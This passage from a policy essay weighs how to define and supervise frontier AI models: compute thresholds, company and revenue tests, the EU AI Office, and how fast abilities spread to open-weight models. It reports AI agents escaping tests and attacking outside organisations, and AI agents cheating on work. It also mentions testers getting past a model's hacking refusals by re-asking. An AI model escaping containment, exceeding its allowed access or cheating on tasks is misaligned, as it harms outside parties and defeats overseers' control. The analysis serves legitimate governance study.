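A body that supervised only frontier models would have had no reason to send many of those letters. The letters are some evidence that a central office can keep track of dozens of developers, though asking for documents is much easier than judging whether a model is safe.

The first formal cases will probably concern frontier companies. In October, Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) described the AI Office's inquiries into OpenAI and Anthropic, whose agents had broken out of tests that summer and attacked outside organisations. On 4 December, Bloomberg's *EU Readies First AI Act Cases Against OpenAI and Anthropic* (Faisal, 2026) reported that formal proceedings could begin that month or slip to January.

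Constantin (2026) reported in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers dispute whether the Act covers these incidents. One likely difficulty is that the Act excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, but not testing in real-world conditions. An agent that escapes from a closed test and hacks a real company does not clearly fit either category. If the exclusion applied, the AI Office would have the same gap in oversight as a product regulator, at the stage where a specialised body should be most useful. No case has yet shown how the office would treat a dangerous model below the threshold.

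### Sunstein's AI Regulatory Commission

In September 2026 the American legal scholar Cass Sunstein proposed a new federal agency that could have a wider remit than the frontier bodies under discussion in Congress. *The AI Regulatory Commission* (Sunstein, 2026) consists of 16 short notes, which he describes as "preliminary, incomplete, and tentative". The commission would ideally have five members and be independent of the president, though Sunstein doubts that the Supreme Court would allow this. It could investigate companies, require regular reports, make rules, impose civil penalties and issue emergency orders against imminent or catastrophic threats. It might have to weigh the costs and benefits of its rules.

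Sunstein does not say which models or companies the commission would cover. The notes refer only to "AI companies", which could mean five frontier developers or thousands of software firms. The agencies offered as precedents do not settle the question, because the Nuclear Regulatory Commission supervises a limited number of dangerous facilities, while the Environmental Protection Agency regulates pollution from sources as different as power stations and cars. An AI agency modelled on the nuclear regulator could cover only the frontier, but one modelled on the environmental regulator would need graded duties to be manageable.

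The proposal also leaves the role of existing regulators undefined. The commission might have to consult the secretaries of defense and state and the White House budget director, but Sunstein does not mention the Food and Drug Administration or the banking regulators. It is also unclear from the notes who would act first if a hospital product failed because of a fault in its model. Sunstein does not settle whether the commission would issue licences or take its funding from AI companies. Licensing every developer would be far more burdensome than licensing a few, so Congress could not sensibly decide on licensing before deciding which developers the commission would cover.

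Requiring officials to weigh costs and benefits could by itself produce duties that vary with a model's risk, since an expensive audit is harder to justify for a harmless model than for a dangerous one. But officials would have to work this out rule by rule, and companies would not know in advance which duties they would face.

### Objections and replies

Maldonado calls rules that cover too many developers a "compliance tax" on models that pose no catastrophic risk, and would keep the frontier category small, leaving privacy and discrimination to separate laws on how people use AI. The EU's tiered rules partly match this approach, because developers below the systemic-risk threshold do not have to run frontier safety tests. Maldonado and the EU differ mainly on whether those developers should have any duties as developers.

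The EU has tried to keep those duties light. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says that a company that modifies someone else's model takes on a model developer's duties only in exceptional cases. The software firm in the hospital example would therefore not normally have to document the original model. The omnibus also extended some of the relief for small companies, such as lower maximum fines, to slightly larger ones. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) defines these as companies with fewer than 750 employees and either annual turnover of no more than €150 million or a balance sheet of no more than €129 million.

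Still, small duties can be wasteful if they apply to everyone. The original Act required all providers and deployers of AI systems to ensure that their staff understood AI sufficiently. The European Parliament and Council later found this particularly burdensome for smaller companies, and now require companies only to take steps to help their staff learn about AI. The basic model duties deserve similar scrutiny. A training summary is useful to writers worried about copyright, but it will rarely reveal a dangerous ability. A short required test for a few severe dangers might improve safety more, though even that would be excessive for the smallest models.

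Spreading experts too thinly is a more serious problem. The AI Office has to understand frontier models, check dozens of other developers and supervise products that range from chatbots to hiring tools. The omnibus entitles it to "adequate resources", but subject to the normal budget process, so no specific sum is guaranteed. The office can appoint outside experts to evaluate models and recover its costs from companies that break the rules on systems under its supervision. It can also send high-risk products that need independent assessment to approved testing bodies at the maker's expense.

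These measures help, but the best reply is that supervising a model does not have to mean studying it closely. Officials can file most developers' documents and investigate only when a complaint, an incident or a test result gives them cause. A body that supervised only frontier developers would save some paperwork, but it would have no documents on a smaller model that turned out to be dangerous. The extra product work under Article 75 is harder to defend on these grounds, since the office will need different staff for it.

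National authorities are the weakest part of the European system. Some countries will have well-staffed offices and others will not, so the same tool may get careful scrutiny in one country and almost none in the next. The EU partly conceded this when it delayed the first high-risk rules by 16 months. But a frontier-only body would leave the same authorities with even less help. Under the AI Act, a small national office can at least ask a developer for documentation that the office could never have produced itself. It would benefit more if the exemption for open-source models were narrower, because local companies can adapt those models most easily.

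Manufacturers complain of duplication, because a machine that contains AI may have to meet both the AI Act and older product-safety law. The European Parliament wanted to move a group of products, including medical devices, out of the Act's direct requirements. The final amendments did this only for machinery, whose safety law must include equivalent AI requirements by August 2028. For the other products in the group, the Commission can exempt them from particular AI Act requirements where product law already gives the same protection. It must specify these cases by August 2027.

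This is a reasonable compromise if officials check that the protection is equivalent. A rule that a machine must stop safely may not cover a model that behaves differently after an update. The complaint is about products, so it is not an argument against supervising models.

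## Where to draw the line, and whether it can hold

A regulator that treats frontier models differently needs to identify them, preferably before training ends. Training compute is the usual test because a developer can estimate it in advance from the size of the network and the amount of training data. Bommasani and colleagues point out that benchmark scores are available only after training, and the number of users only after release.

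### Estimating training compute

Developers measure the training data of a language model in tokens, short pieces of text that are typically a word or part of one. A standard, "dense" network uses all its parameters for every token. It performs about two operations per parameter to make a prediction, a multiplication and an addition, and about four more to work out how the parameters should change. This gives a simple estimate:

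training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Suppose a developer trains a dense model with 200 billion parameters on 20 trillion tokens:

6 × (2 × 10^11) × (2 × 10^13) = 2.4 × 10^25 operations

The result is more than twice the EU's threshold of 10^25, but only about a quarter of the 10^26 that California, New York and the July FRONTIER Act use. The model would therefore count as a frontier model under the EU threshold but not under the American one. The developer would have to train a network of this size on about 83 trillion tokens to reach the American threshold.

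Many models use only some of their parameters for each token, and for these models the calculation should include only the active parameters. A model with a trillion parameters might use 50 billion for each token. Training it on the same 20 trillion tokens would take about 6 × 10^24 operations, which is below both lines. An official who mistakenly entered the full trillion would get 1.2 × 10^26, which is above both.

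The formula is approximate, but most models are far enough from a threshold for that not to matter. Arnold and Bernardo (2025), of the Institute for Law & AI, a research organisation, commented on an early version of the California report in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*. They expect order-of-magnitude differences to make it clear to most developers whether their models cross a threshold. They prefer compute to most other tests for now because it is clear and hard to manipulate.

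### What counts as training

Whether a model close to the line crosses it depends on accounting rules that most laws lack. Developers increasingly train models on text that other models produce. Producing a token takes only two operations per parameter, so the 200-billion-parameter model would use about 4 × 10^24 operations to write 10 trillion tokens for a successor to learn from. A successor whose own training run took 9.7 × 10^25 operations would pass 10^26 only if the law also counted the operations used to write that text.

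*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025), a paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, lists several more of these puzzles. Training runs often fail partway and restart from an earlier point, and a law could count the repeated work either once or twice. Some future models may keep learning while people use them, so that training never clearly ends. A frontier model might also discover a far more efficient design, which its developer then uses to train a second model below the threshold. Lawmakers would have to decide whether the second model inherits the status of the first.

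All of these questions can be answered, as Ball and Ramakrishnan concede. But two states using the same figure could answer them differently and so disagree about whether a model is covered. Developers would have reason to choose the accounting that kept them just under the line, and regulators would then have to inspect training records to settle a question that has little to do with safety.

Regulators can check compute better than some other quantities, because data centre operators may be able to confirm how much a developer used. Without some outside check, each company could decide for itself whether a law applies to it. Bommasani and colleagues warn, citing earlier AI rules in New York, that such a law may have little effect.

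### Why a fixed line drifts

The same number of operations produces a more capable model each year. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, put gains in algorithmic efficiency at around 400% a year. Even if the compute needed for some ability fell only fourfold a year, an ability that now takes 10^26 operations would take 2.5 × 10^25 next year and about 6 × 10^24 the year after. By then it would be available in models below both the EU and American thresholds.

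Meanwhile computing gets cheaper, so more developers can afford to cross the line. No model had reached 10^26 operations when President Biden's executive order adopted the figure in 2023. According to Maldonado, xAI's Grok 3 became the first to do so in February 2025, and the research group Epoch AI projects roughly 30 notable models above it by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. A fixed line can therefore end up covering large models that have become ordinary while missing small ones that match the models lawmakers had in mind.

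The burden of a low line is already disputed in Washington. In October 2026 David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, attacked a draft bill that set the line at 10^25 operations and that he said Anthropic had written. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) quotes his prediction that it would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley". Leading models now use roughly 10^27 operations, according to Sacks in EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*. The 200-billion-parameter model in the example would therefore count as frontier despite using about a fortieth of the compute of leading models.

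The objection to calling such a model "frontier" is fair, but the prediction about Silicon Valley looks exaggerated. Most start-ups adapt other companies' models and never run a training job of this size. A low threshold would cover them mainly if the law added the original developer's compute to their own.

### How ability leaks past the line

The thresholds date from a time when developers spent about 99% of training compute on the main run, in which a model learns to predict text. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, which relied heavily on reinforcement learning, a later stage in which the model attempts problems and an algorithm strengthens whatever led to good answers. Ball and Ramakrishnan reported that by mid-2025 observers thought training after the main run took 10% to 20% of training compute. Caputo (2025) saw serious consequences for regulations that assume the old method will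 continue.

A law can partly address this by counting the operations used in every stage of training. That would not help if later stages produce more improvement per operation than the first, as many developers expected, because two models with the same total operations could then have very different abilities.

Models like o1 also do better when they use more computation on each answer, and no measure of training compute includes this. OpenAI's smaller o1-mini beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics, though Ball and Ramakrishnan thought it almost certainly fell below 10^26. A user can also run dozens of small models on different parts of a task. A regulator that wants to know what a model can do therefore has to test it with plenty of time and computing power, however much compute was used to train it.

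Training compute still matters. Arnold and Bernardo observe that when two models use the same amount of computation per answer, the one with more training compute tends to do better. They also expect the largest models to be the most likely to show new and risky abilities. Officials can reasonably use training compute to decide which models to look at first, but a low figure is weak evidence that a model can be ignored.

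Distillation is a more direct way around a compute threshold. A developer could train a 10-billion-parameter model on 2 trillion tokens of a stronger model's output with about 1.2 × 10^23 operations, less than an eight-hundredth of the American threshold. Maldonado mentions other routes, such as storing the parameters less precisely or removing the least useful ones. A law could add the large model's training compute to the small one's total, but then thousands of modest models would count as frontier because their training data included some text from a leading chatbot.

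Modification by other people raises a similar problem. The final version of SB 1047, a California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have treated an altered frontier model as a new one only if the alteration took at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. This would have protected ordinary businesses that adapt models. But removing a model's safeguards takes far less computing than that, so the amount of computing used in a change is a poor measure of the danger it adds.

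Arnold and Bernardo sensibly suggest treating copies and derivatives according to each rule's purpose. One filing can cover a family of similar models if a duty mainly produces paperwork. But a rule meant to prevent a particular danger may have to apply to derivatives too, because a developer could otherwise escape it with a cheap copy.

### Other ways to define the frontier

Instead of using a fixed figure, a law could tie the line to the leading model, for example by covering every model trained with at least a tenth of the compute of the largest known run. If that run used 10^27 operations, the line would be at 10^26, and it would rise with larger runs without any action by officials. The covered group would stay small, but, as with the EU's comparison with the most advanced models, a dangerous model could drop out as the leaders advanced. Officials would also need reliable compute figures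 for the leading model, which companies often keep secret.

The version of SB 1047 that the California Senate passed in May 2024 had the opposite effect. As the Institute for Law & AI's *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* explains, it covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations *or* models expected to perform as well as a 10^26 model from 2024. The second test fixed the level of ability, so the bill would have covered more models as that ability became cheaper to achieve. After industry complained, legislators replaced that test with a requirement that training cost more than $100 million, and a model had to meet both tests to be covered. This protected small developers but left out capable models that were cheap to train. Whether a definition joins its tests with "or" or "and" therefore determines whether it will cover too many models or too few as technology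 improves.

An agency could test capabilities directly, for example by regulating any model that scored above a set level on a test of finding software vulnerabilities. Maldonado wants Congress to have the Center for AI Standards and Innovation develop a definition of this kind, and Hassabis's proposed standards body would also use benchmarks. These tests would catch a distilled model as readily as an expensive one. But they come too late to control training, and it is hard to write a test that captures what a general-purpose model can do.

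A capability test can also discourage the research it depends on, because a developer that finds a dangerous ability in its model may come under regulation as a result. Ball and Ramakrishnan think this is especially harmful while the public relies on developers for most of what it knows about their models. Having an outside body run the tests would reduce the problem, but the body would first have to decide which models to test. Arnold and Bernardo therefore favour using compute as a first filter and capability tests as a second. This saves effort on large, harmless models, but it misses small, dangerous ones unless officials can also test models below the compute threshold.

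*Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* describes another possibility, borrowed from American chemicals law. The Environmental Protection Agency keeps a list of substances that companies have made in the United States. A substance missing from the list is legally "new" and faces extra controls. An AI agency could likewise treat unfamiliar models as frontier and release them from the strictest rules once it understood them. This approach suits the worry about undiscovered abilities but works less well for known dangers, because a model that officials understand might still give usable instructions for making a pathogen.

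Finally, an agency can have a call-in power, like the European Commission's power to designate models below its compute threshold. Arnold and Bernardo describe a matching power to remove models from the category, for instance after they have been used for months without contributing to the risk in question. Both powers let officials correct individual mistakes without changing the definition for everyone.

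| Type of line | Who can change it | How quickly | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed compute figure, as in SB 53 | The legislature | The time it takes to pass a law | Goes out of date in both directions |
| Compute figure that officials can amend, as in the EU | The European Commission, unless the Parliament or Council objects | Three months for objections, which either can extend to six, plus drafting time | May still measure the wrong thing |
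| Fraction of the leading model's compute | Nobody has to, as it moves by itself | As soon as officials learn of a larger run | Lets dangerous models drop out as the leaders advance |
| Capability test | The body that maintains the test | As fast as it can write and check new tests | Gives results only after training |
| Agency list of familiar models | The agency | The time needed to study each model | Familiar models can be dangerous |
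| Call-in power | The agency, one model at a time | As soon as it has enough evidence | Somebody must notice the model first |

SB 53 requires an annual review of its definitions, but the review cannot change them. The June 2026 House draft had much the same arrangement. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, the director of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation would have made yearly recommendations on the key definitions, beginning by January 2028. The Commerce Department could have decided which modifications to a model were "substantial".

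Combining rows of the table seems better than relying on any single one. Compute can identify the developers who must notify the regulator, capability tests can determine who gets the heavier duties, and a call-in power can cover exceptions. Bommasani and colleagues take a similar view of compute, and add that governments should be able to change both the threshold and the measure itself. But each extra test makes it harder for a company to predict its obligations, and a small agency may lack the staff to run them all.

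### Legal limits on moving the line

American lawmakers can define "frontier model" in a statute or leave the definition to an agency. A statutory definition is harder to challenge in court but hard to change. Agencies know more about the technology and can act faster, though *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* shows that they can still be slow.

A federal agency normally has to publish a proposed change, invite comments, respond to them, publish the final rule and then wait at least 30 to 60 days before it takes effect. The steps up to the final rule's publication can take several months or several years. For economically important rules, review by a White House office typically adds several months. If a change to a compute threshold took 18 months, developers could release two or three generations of models before it applied.

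Agencies can skip some of these steps for good cause. The Commerce Department waived a 30-day wait in October 2023 when it restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China. Congress could also shorten the process for a particular definition or set a deadline. But a faster process could miss mistakes that comments from companies and researchers might have revealed, and a sudden change could bring a developer under new rules in the middle of a training run.

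Rules based on computing power can fail if they are updated too slowly, as US export controls on supercomputers did in the 1990s. The controls defined a supercomputer by the number of theoretical operations it could perform each second. Ordinary commercial machines soon reached that speed, and the government had to raise the threshold repeatedly to avoid hurting its own computer industry, until the measure became obsolete. For several years the controls were ineffective at best. A frontier law could fail in the same way if its regulator can change the threshold for training operations but not replace that measure.

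The Supreme Court made it riskier for an agency to stretch an old definition when it ended Chevron deference in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* in 2024. Under that doctrine, judges accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. In 2010, for example, the Department of Energy decided that "small electric motors" included motors of up to three horsepower. Manufacturers sued, arguing that anything above one horsepower was too powerful to be small, and lost because the court deferred to the department. In a similar case today, the judge would decide which reading was better, unless Congress had given the department authority to define the term.

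The same could happen with "frontier model". Suppose Congress covered every model that performed as well as one trained with 10^26 operations in 2024, but didn't say who should work out the equivalent compute for later years. If an agency set the figure for 2027 at 3 × 10^25 operations, any developer just above it could sue. Congress could solve this problem by explicitly allowing the agency to update the compute figure, but that might not allow the agency to count the computation used to generate answers or switch to capability tests.

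A very broad permission could face constitutional objections. When Congress delegates the power to make rules, it must give the agency an "intelligible principle" to follow. Courts have accepted vague principles for decades, and the Supreme Court has struck down statutes on this ground only twice, both times in 1935. But some justices want a stricter test. Under the major questions doctrine, which the court first named in 2022, agencies also need clear authority from Congress to decide questions of great economic and political importance. How to regulate an industry's most valuable products might well be such a question.

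Congress can reduce these risks by naming the agency, listing the factors it may consider and stating the definition's purpose. Arnold and Bernardo recommend a purpose clause, which might allow the definition to be updated only to cover models that are the most advanced in some field or that substantially increase a named risk. It would reassure companies that a law about catastrophes could not gradually expand to cover everyday chatbots. They also suggest reviews on a predictable schedule, with faster changes when necessary. The July FRONTIER Act explicitly allows its thresholds to be raised but not lowered, which deals with the legal risk but only half of the technical problem.

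### Drawing the line round companies

Some of these difficulties disappear if the law identifies companies instead of models. Ball argued in 2025 that the frontier moves so fast that a threshold for models would soon catch small firms that might be unable to comply. Developers were already adjusting models almost weekly, which made it hard to say where one model ended and the next began. The companies at the frontier change more slowly. Ball wanted competing private bodies to oversee developers, who would join them voluntarily, but a public regulator could draw the same kind of line.

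Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample wording covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on developing general-purpose AI in the previous calendar year, or who plans to do so in the current one. Without the reference to plans, a rich newcomer could train and release a powerful model before the year ended and the rule applied to it.

They compare AI developers with banks. Regulators supervise a bank as a whole institution because a failure in its procedures can make a safe product risky overnight. Developers of AI services similarly keep changing models, defending them against attackers and connecting them to other systems long after release. A drug, by contrast, does not usually become more dangerous because of something its manufacturer does after it leaves the factory. The bank comparison works less well for open-weight models, which leave the developer's control much as a drug leaves the factory.

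A line drawn around companies rather than models can cover risks that do not belong to any one model. A rival government might steal an algorithm and use it to build its own system, or an employee might sabotage the software that guards a laboratory's models. Ball and Ramakrishnan also imagine a developer with two models. The more capable one can carry out long projects by itself but contains no secret information about biological weapons. The other is much weaker but was trained on dangerous, unpublished biological data. Each might pass a safety test, yet together they could be a serious threat, and a regulator confined to models above a threshold would examine only the more capable one.

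For the same reason, a company line can cover a large developer's smaller models, such as the open-weight model in the hospital example. The frontier body could require the company to test that model before publishing it, but only if the company's duties extend beyond its frontier models. Most of the duties in the July FRONTIER Act apply only to frontier models.

Regulators could also stop arguing about what counts as a new model. A company might report at fixed intervals on any dangerous abilities it had found in anything it was building or using, and tell the regulator before a major decision that could greatly increase those abilities, whether it called the change an update or a release. Someone would still have to judge which decisions were major, but they would at least be judging risk.

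### Revenue tests

Lawmakers have mostly used revenue to pick out large developers. The June 2026 House draft would have required those with more than $500 million in revenue to publish and follow a safety framework and hire an independent verifier, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan. ArentFox Schiff's *House GAAIA Discussion Draft Proposes Federal AI Governance Framework* adds that the test used gross revenue from the previous calendar year and included the company's affiliates. A company also had to have trained or started training a frontier model, so a supermarket chain with billions in sales would not have been covered for experimenting with a small chatbot.

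Revenue is easy to check because companies already report it to tax authorities and investors. Counting affiliates stops a developer from staying under the threshold by moving its sales into a subsidiary. Ball and Ramakrishnan expect accounting tricks to be fairly easy to spot, because so few companies can claim to be at the frontier, and courts and banking regulators have long experience of disregarding artificial divisions between companies.

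But revenue measures how much a company sells, which may have little to do with how dangerous its models are. A laboratory could raise several billion dollars from investors and train a leading model before selling anything, and the June draft's $50 million minimum would have exempted it from even the basic duties. Because the draft used the previous year's revenue, a company whose sales rose from $40 million in 2026 to $2 billion in 2027 would also have remained exempt until January 2028. Spending on AI research, which Ball and Ramakrishnan prefer, is a better guide to what a company may be about to build, though officials would have to decide which salaries and computers to count.

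### What a company line misses

Bommasani and colleagues warned that ordinary measures of company size can mislead. Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI looked fairly small by number of employees when the California report came out in 2025. A spending test would catch companies like these but miss an efficient newcomer. A start-up that trained a dangerous model for $20 million would fall far below a $1 billion threshold. A regulator who learned of the danger would be unable to act because the company had spent too little, however dangerous the model was.

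Arnold and Bernardo therefore preferred compute, combined with other tests, to developer-level thresholds. They disagree less than it seems with Ball and Ramakrishnan, who accept that a law could use a compute threshold to select companies and then regulate everything those companies do. Such a law would cover a leading developer's small models but not a large company that only uses AI. It would still miss a start-up with neither a large model nor a large budget.

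Ball and Ramakrishnan write in the Carnegie paper that if models well behind the frontier could help many people make biological weapons, company-based rules would still be necessary for the leading developers but might not be adequate. They "do not have any very good answer" on how to regulate the remaining models. A second company-based scheme might work while only a manageable number of firms could build such models. Once too many firms could, governments might consider restricting who could possess or use the models, which would threaten personal liberty and probably fail without close international cooperation.

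A call-in power would cover the period in which the start-up is one of a few firms with the dangerous ability, if officials found the model before its release. It would do much less about a model with no accountable company behind it. Volunteers in several countries might train one together, or an anonymous user might alter a published model and upload the result. A regulator could ask websites to remove the files, and police could pursue people who misused them, but there would be no developer whom the regulator could order to fix the model or test the next one. For these cases, Ball and Ramakrishnan recommend spending heavily to protect critical infrastructure, including on defences built with frontier models.

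## How much danger comes from models below the frontier

A start-up or anonymous developer outside a frontier body's reach is a concern only if its model can do serious harm. A model below the frontier can be dangerous because it has an ability that once required the best model in the world but now costs little to obtain, because the harm never required a very capable model, or because its safeguards are weaker than those of leading models.

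### How abilities spread

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, explain how abilities become cheap. In their model, money buys computing and computing buys performance:

performance = f_a(f_h(investment))

The function f_h converts dollars into operations and improves as chips become better value. f_a converts operations into performance and improves as researchers find better algorithms. Either improvement lets a developer reach a given level of performance with less money, which Pilz and colleagues call the access effect. It also lets a developer who spends the same amount get a better model, which they call the performance effect.

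Suppose a dangerous ability appears once models pass a certain level of performance. A company that spends hundreds of millions of dollars reaches that level first. Later a firm with a moderate budget can reach it, and eventually so can a university group or an individual. By then the leading company has a much better model, which may have new and more dangerous abilities.

The leaders' advantage may even grow, because they keep raising their spending and often keep their best algorithms secret. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Anthropic's spending on computing is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. But performance on a particular task can reach a ceiling, beyond which a better model is no more useful. If that happens with a dangerous task, smaller developers catch up, and a year-old model may be as dangerous as a new one.

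Pilz and colleagues conclude that overseeing the largest developers helps with the most severe risks "at least for a time". Their model supports starting at the frontier, but how long that will be enough depends on how fast costs fall and how people obtain models.

### The cost of using and the cost of training

In September 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the cost of using a model to reach a given benchmark score was falling 13-fold a year. If that rate applied to cyberattacks, an attack that needed $1,300 of model time this year would need $100 next year. The cost of use determines how many people can afford to run a model. The estimate doesn't cover the cost of training, which determines how many organisations can build one.

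Estimates vary considerably with the task. Another analysis by Epoch AI looked at FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. OpenAI's o4-mini used about 43 million tokens to solve about 27% of them in April 2025, while GPT-5.2 needed only 5 million in December. After adjusting for the price per token, the cost fell about threefold in eight months. The analysis put the general trend at very roughly five- to tenfold a year. *The Price of Progress* (2025) reviews earlier studies whose estimates ranged from about threefold to a thousandfold.

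None of these figures applies to training. Use can become cheaper because a model reaches its answers in fewer words, or because the developer spent more on training to get a small model that is cheap to run. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes an August 2025 finding that recent models were trained on 20 times as much data per parameter as an influential 2022 formula recommended. The price of using a model can therefore fall sharply while its training compute stays above a legal threshold.

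The training examples in Pilz and colleagues' paper show slower falls in cost. Training a program to recognise images with 93% accuracy cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021, a fall of nearly fourfold a year. OpenAI's GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million to train in 2020. Two years later the company Mosaic matched its performance for a tenth of the price, a fall of a little over threefold a year. Both examples are old, and neither involves a dangerous ability.

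### How far behind open-weight models are

Few people who want an ability that older models already have will train their own model, because they can download one. The time open-weight models take to match the leading closed ones is therefore a better guide to when an ability becomes common.

In the newest estimate on its page, from October 2026, Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, was as good at hacking as the best closed models had been six to seven months earlier. On a broader index of ability, it put the average delay since January 2026 at four months.

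Government testers have found similar delays. In July 2026 Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested GLM-5.2, the predecessor of GLM-5.3. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that GLM-5.2 did about as well on 70 short tasks as closed models released four months before it. On a simulated attack against a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got as far as a model almost seven months older. Open-weight models had trailed by six to ten months through most of 2025. The simulated networks had no active defenders. AISI also warns that the results do not predict whether open-weight models will match the unusually large advances of two closed models in April 2026.

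America's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) reached a similar conclusion. Its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the model's overall abilities resembled those of OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released six months earlier.

Open-weight models may look better on public benchmarks than they are, because developers can train on the published questions, deliberately or not. *How far behind are open models?* estimates that open models trail the frontier by four to six months on public benchmarks but eight to ten on private ones. Z.ai placed GLM-5.2's coding between Anthropic's Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, but on CAISI's unpublished software test the model did significantly worse than the older Opus 4.6. The real delay may therefore be nearer to nine months than four for some kinds of work, which is still short compared with the time it takes to pass legislation.

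An open-weight model can exceed the legal compute threshold for a frontier model, but a revenue test can still exempt its developer from some duties. Z.ai made what was probably the most capable open-weight model of mid-2026. According to CAISI, the company's 2025 revenue was $105 million. That is far below the $500 million at which California's heavier duties begin, so the state's law did not require Z.ai to publish a safety framework.

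### How long an ability stays above the line

Suppose a dangerous ability first appears in a model trained with 10^27 operations, roughly what leading models now use, and that the compute needed to reproduce it falls by the same factor every year. The time before a developer can build it below a fixed threshold is:

years above the line = log(original compute ÷ threshold) ÷ log(yearly fall)

If the threshold is 10^26 and the compute needed falls fourfold each year, this is log 10 ÷ log 4, or about 1.7 years. The table gives the result for other assumptions. The slowest rate comes from Pilz and colleagues, who report that the compute needed for image recognition halved every nine months between 2012 and 2022. The tenfold rate is hypothetical. The last column keeps the threshold at a tenth of the leading model's training compute, which is assumed to grow fourfold a year.

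| Yearly fall in compute needed | Threshold of 10^26 | Threshold of 10^25 | A tenth of the leader's compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | 30 months | 60 months | 12 months |
| 4-fold | 20 months | 40 months | 10 months |
| 10-fold | 12 months | 24 months | 7 months |

A threshold that rises with the leading models stops covering a given ability soonest, because the threshold rises while the compute needed for that ability falls. At the fourfold rate, a body overseeing only models above such a threshold would have only ten months before someone could build the same ability outside its remit.

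The first developers to reproduce a frontier model's ability would still need a fair amount of money. If the original model cost $500 million to train, and chips also doubled in value for money every two years, reproducing its ability after 20 months would cost about $28 million. Many companies but few individuals could afford that.

The calculation assumes that the later developer starts from scratch. Open-weight models match the frontier after a measured delay of four to seven months, much less than 20 months, so people can download an ability well before a developer could train it independently with under 10^26 operations. Open-weight developers either use a great deal of compute themselves or have shortcuts.

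### How much distillation explains

Distillation is the most disputed shortcut. On 8 September 2026 three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distillation on an "industrial scale", The Next Web reported in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. The practice is common and not in itself illegal, though OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers from using it to build competing models.

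Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026) describes a disagreement over how much training on the outputs of American models matters. An unnamed American official said Washington considered it the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers called it one factor among several. Chinese officials had reportedly defended it in July as a standard technique. These sources all either have an interest in the answer or speak anonymously about people who do. A better test would compare similar models trained with and without those outputs, but the companies that could run it have little reason to publish the results.

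If dangerous abilities spread mainly through distillation, a frontier body could slow that spread by requiring leading companies to detect customers who collect outputs in bulk, and it would not need authority over the smaller models. If Chinese developers mostly rely on their own research, such controls would gain little time.

Distillation may also spread some abilities better than others. If a closed model refuses questions about dangerous pathogens, models trained on its outputs have few answers on that subject to learn from, but they may learn skills useful for hacking from its ordinary programming answers. However, these models don't necessarily copy the refusals, and they can be trained on biological knowledge from other sources.

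### Harms that never needed a leading model

Many harms do not require a frontier model. A fraudster can use a model several generations old to write a convincing message in the victim's language. A lender can discriminate with a scoring program that contains no language model. Pilz and colleagues pointed out in 2023 that models were already producing racist and sexist content, and those models are now far behind the frontier.

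For work such as fraud, models are often already good enough that further improvement adds little. A better model may make each fraudulent message only slightly more persuasive, but a cheaper one lets a gang send many more. Tests of new frontier models would reveal little about this problem, because the change is in price, not ability.

Faulty advice is a little different, because better models should make fewer mistakes. A hospital that picks an old model to save money may therefore get more errors than one that pays for the best, but a frontier body would oversee neither the old model nor the hospital. Consumer, equality and medical law already applies to most of these harms, whatever the size of the model. These harms strongly support having capable existing regulators, but give little reason to send AI evaluators to look for fraud.

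Specialised biological models are a harder case. Pilz and colleagues give the example of AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins and took only about 10^20 operations to train, a millionth of the American threshold. They expect most dangerous abilities to appear first in large general-purpose models, but warn that tools similar to AlphaFold could play a crucial role in developing biological weapons. No plausible compute threshold for language models would cover these tools, and if only researchers use them, they may not have a product regulator either.

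### Safeguards that users can remove

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it can no longer monitor or ban people who run their own copies, and those people can often remove the model's refusals with a little extra training.

DeepSeek's V4-Pro occasionally refused a hacking task, but AISI's testers got around this by asking again a few times. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious requests about hacking but none of ten tasks that involved building a working attack from a known software flaw. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often and in more detail than the American models did, though less often than other Chinese models. CAISI scored whether the model answered and how fully, but not whether it was right, so some of those answers may have been useless.

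A more capable model is therefore not always more dangerous. For a criminal, the most useful model may be the best one without working safeguards, which is usually some months behind the frontier. Its lower cost adds to the attraction. At the developers' advertised prices, a full run of AISI's simulated network attack cost about $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.5 and $1.19 with V4-Pro, although V4-Pro did not get as far.

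### How often agents cheat

Models can also cause harm when nobody is trying to misuse them. In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan published a set of tests that measure, among other things, how often AI agents cheat on ordinary work. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* reports the share of runs in which each of 20 models cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. The company keeps the scenarios private so that developers cannot train on them.

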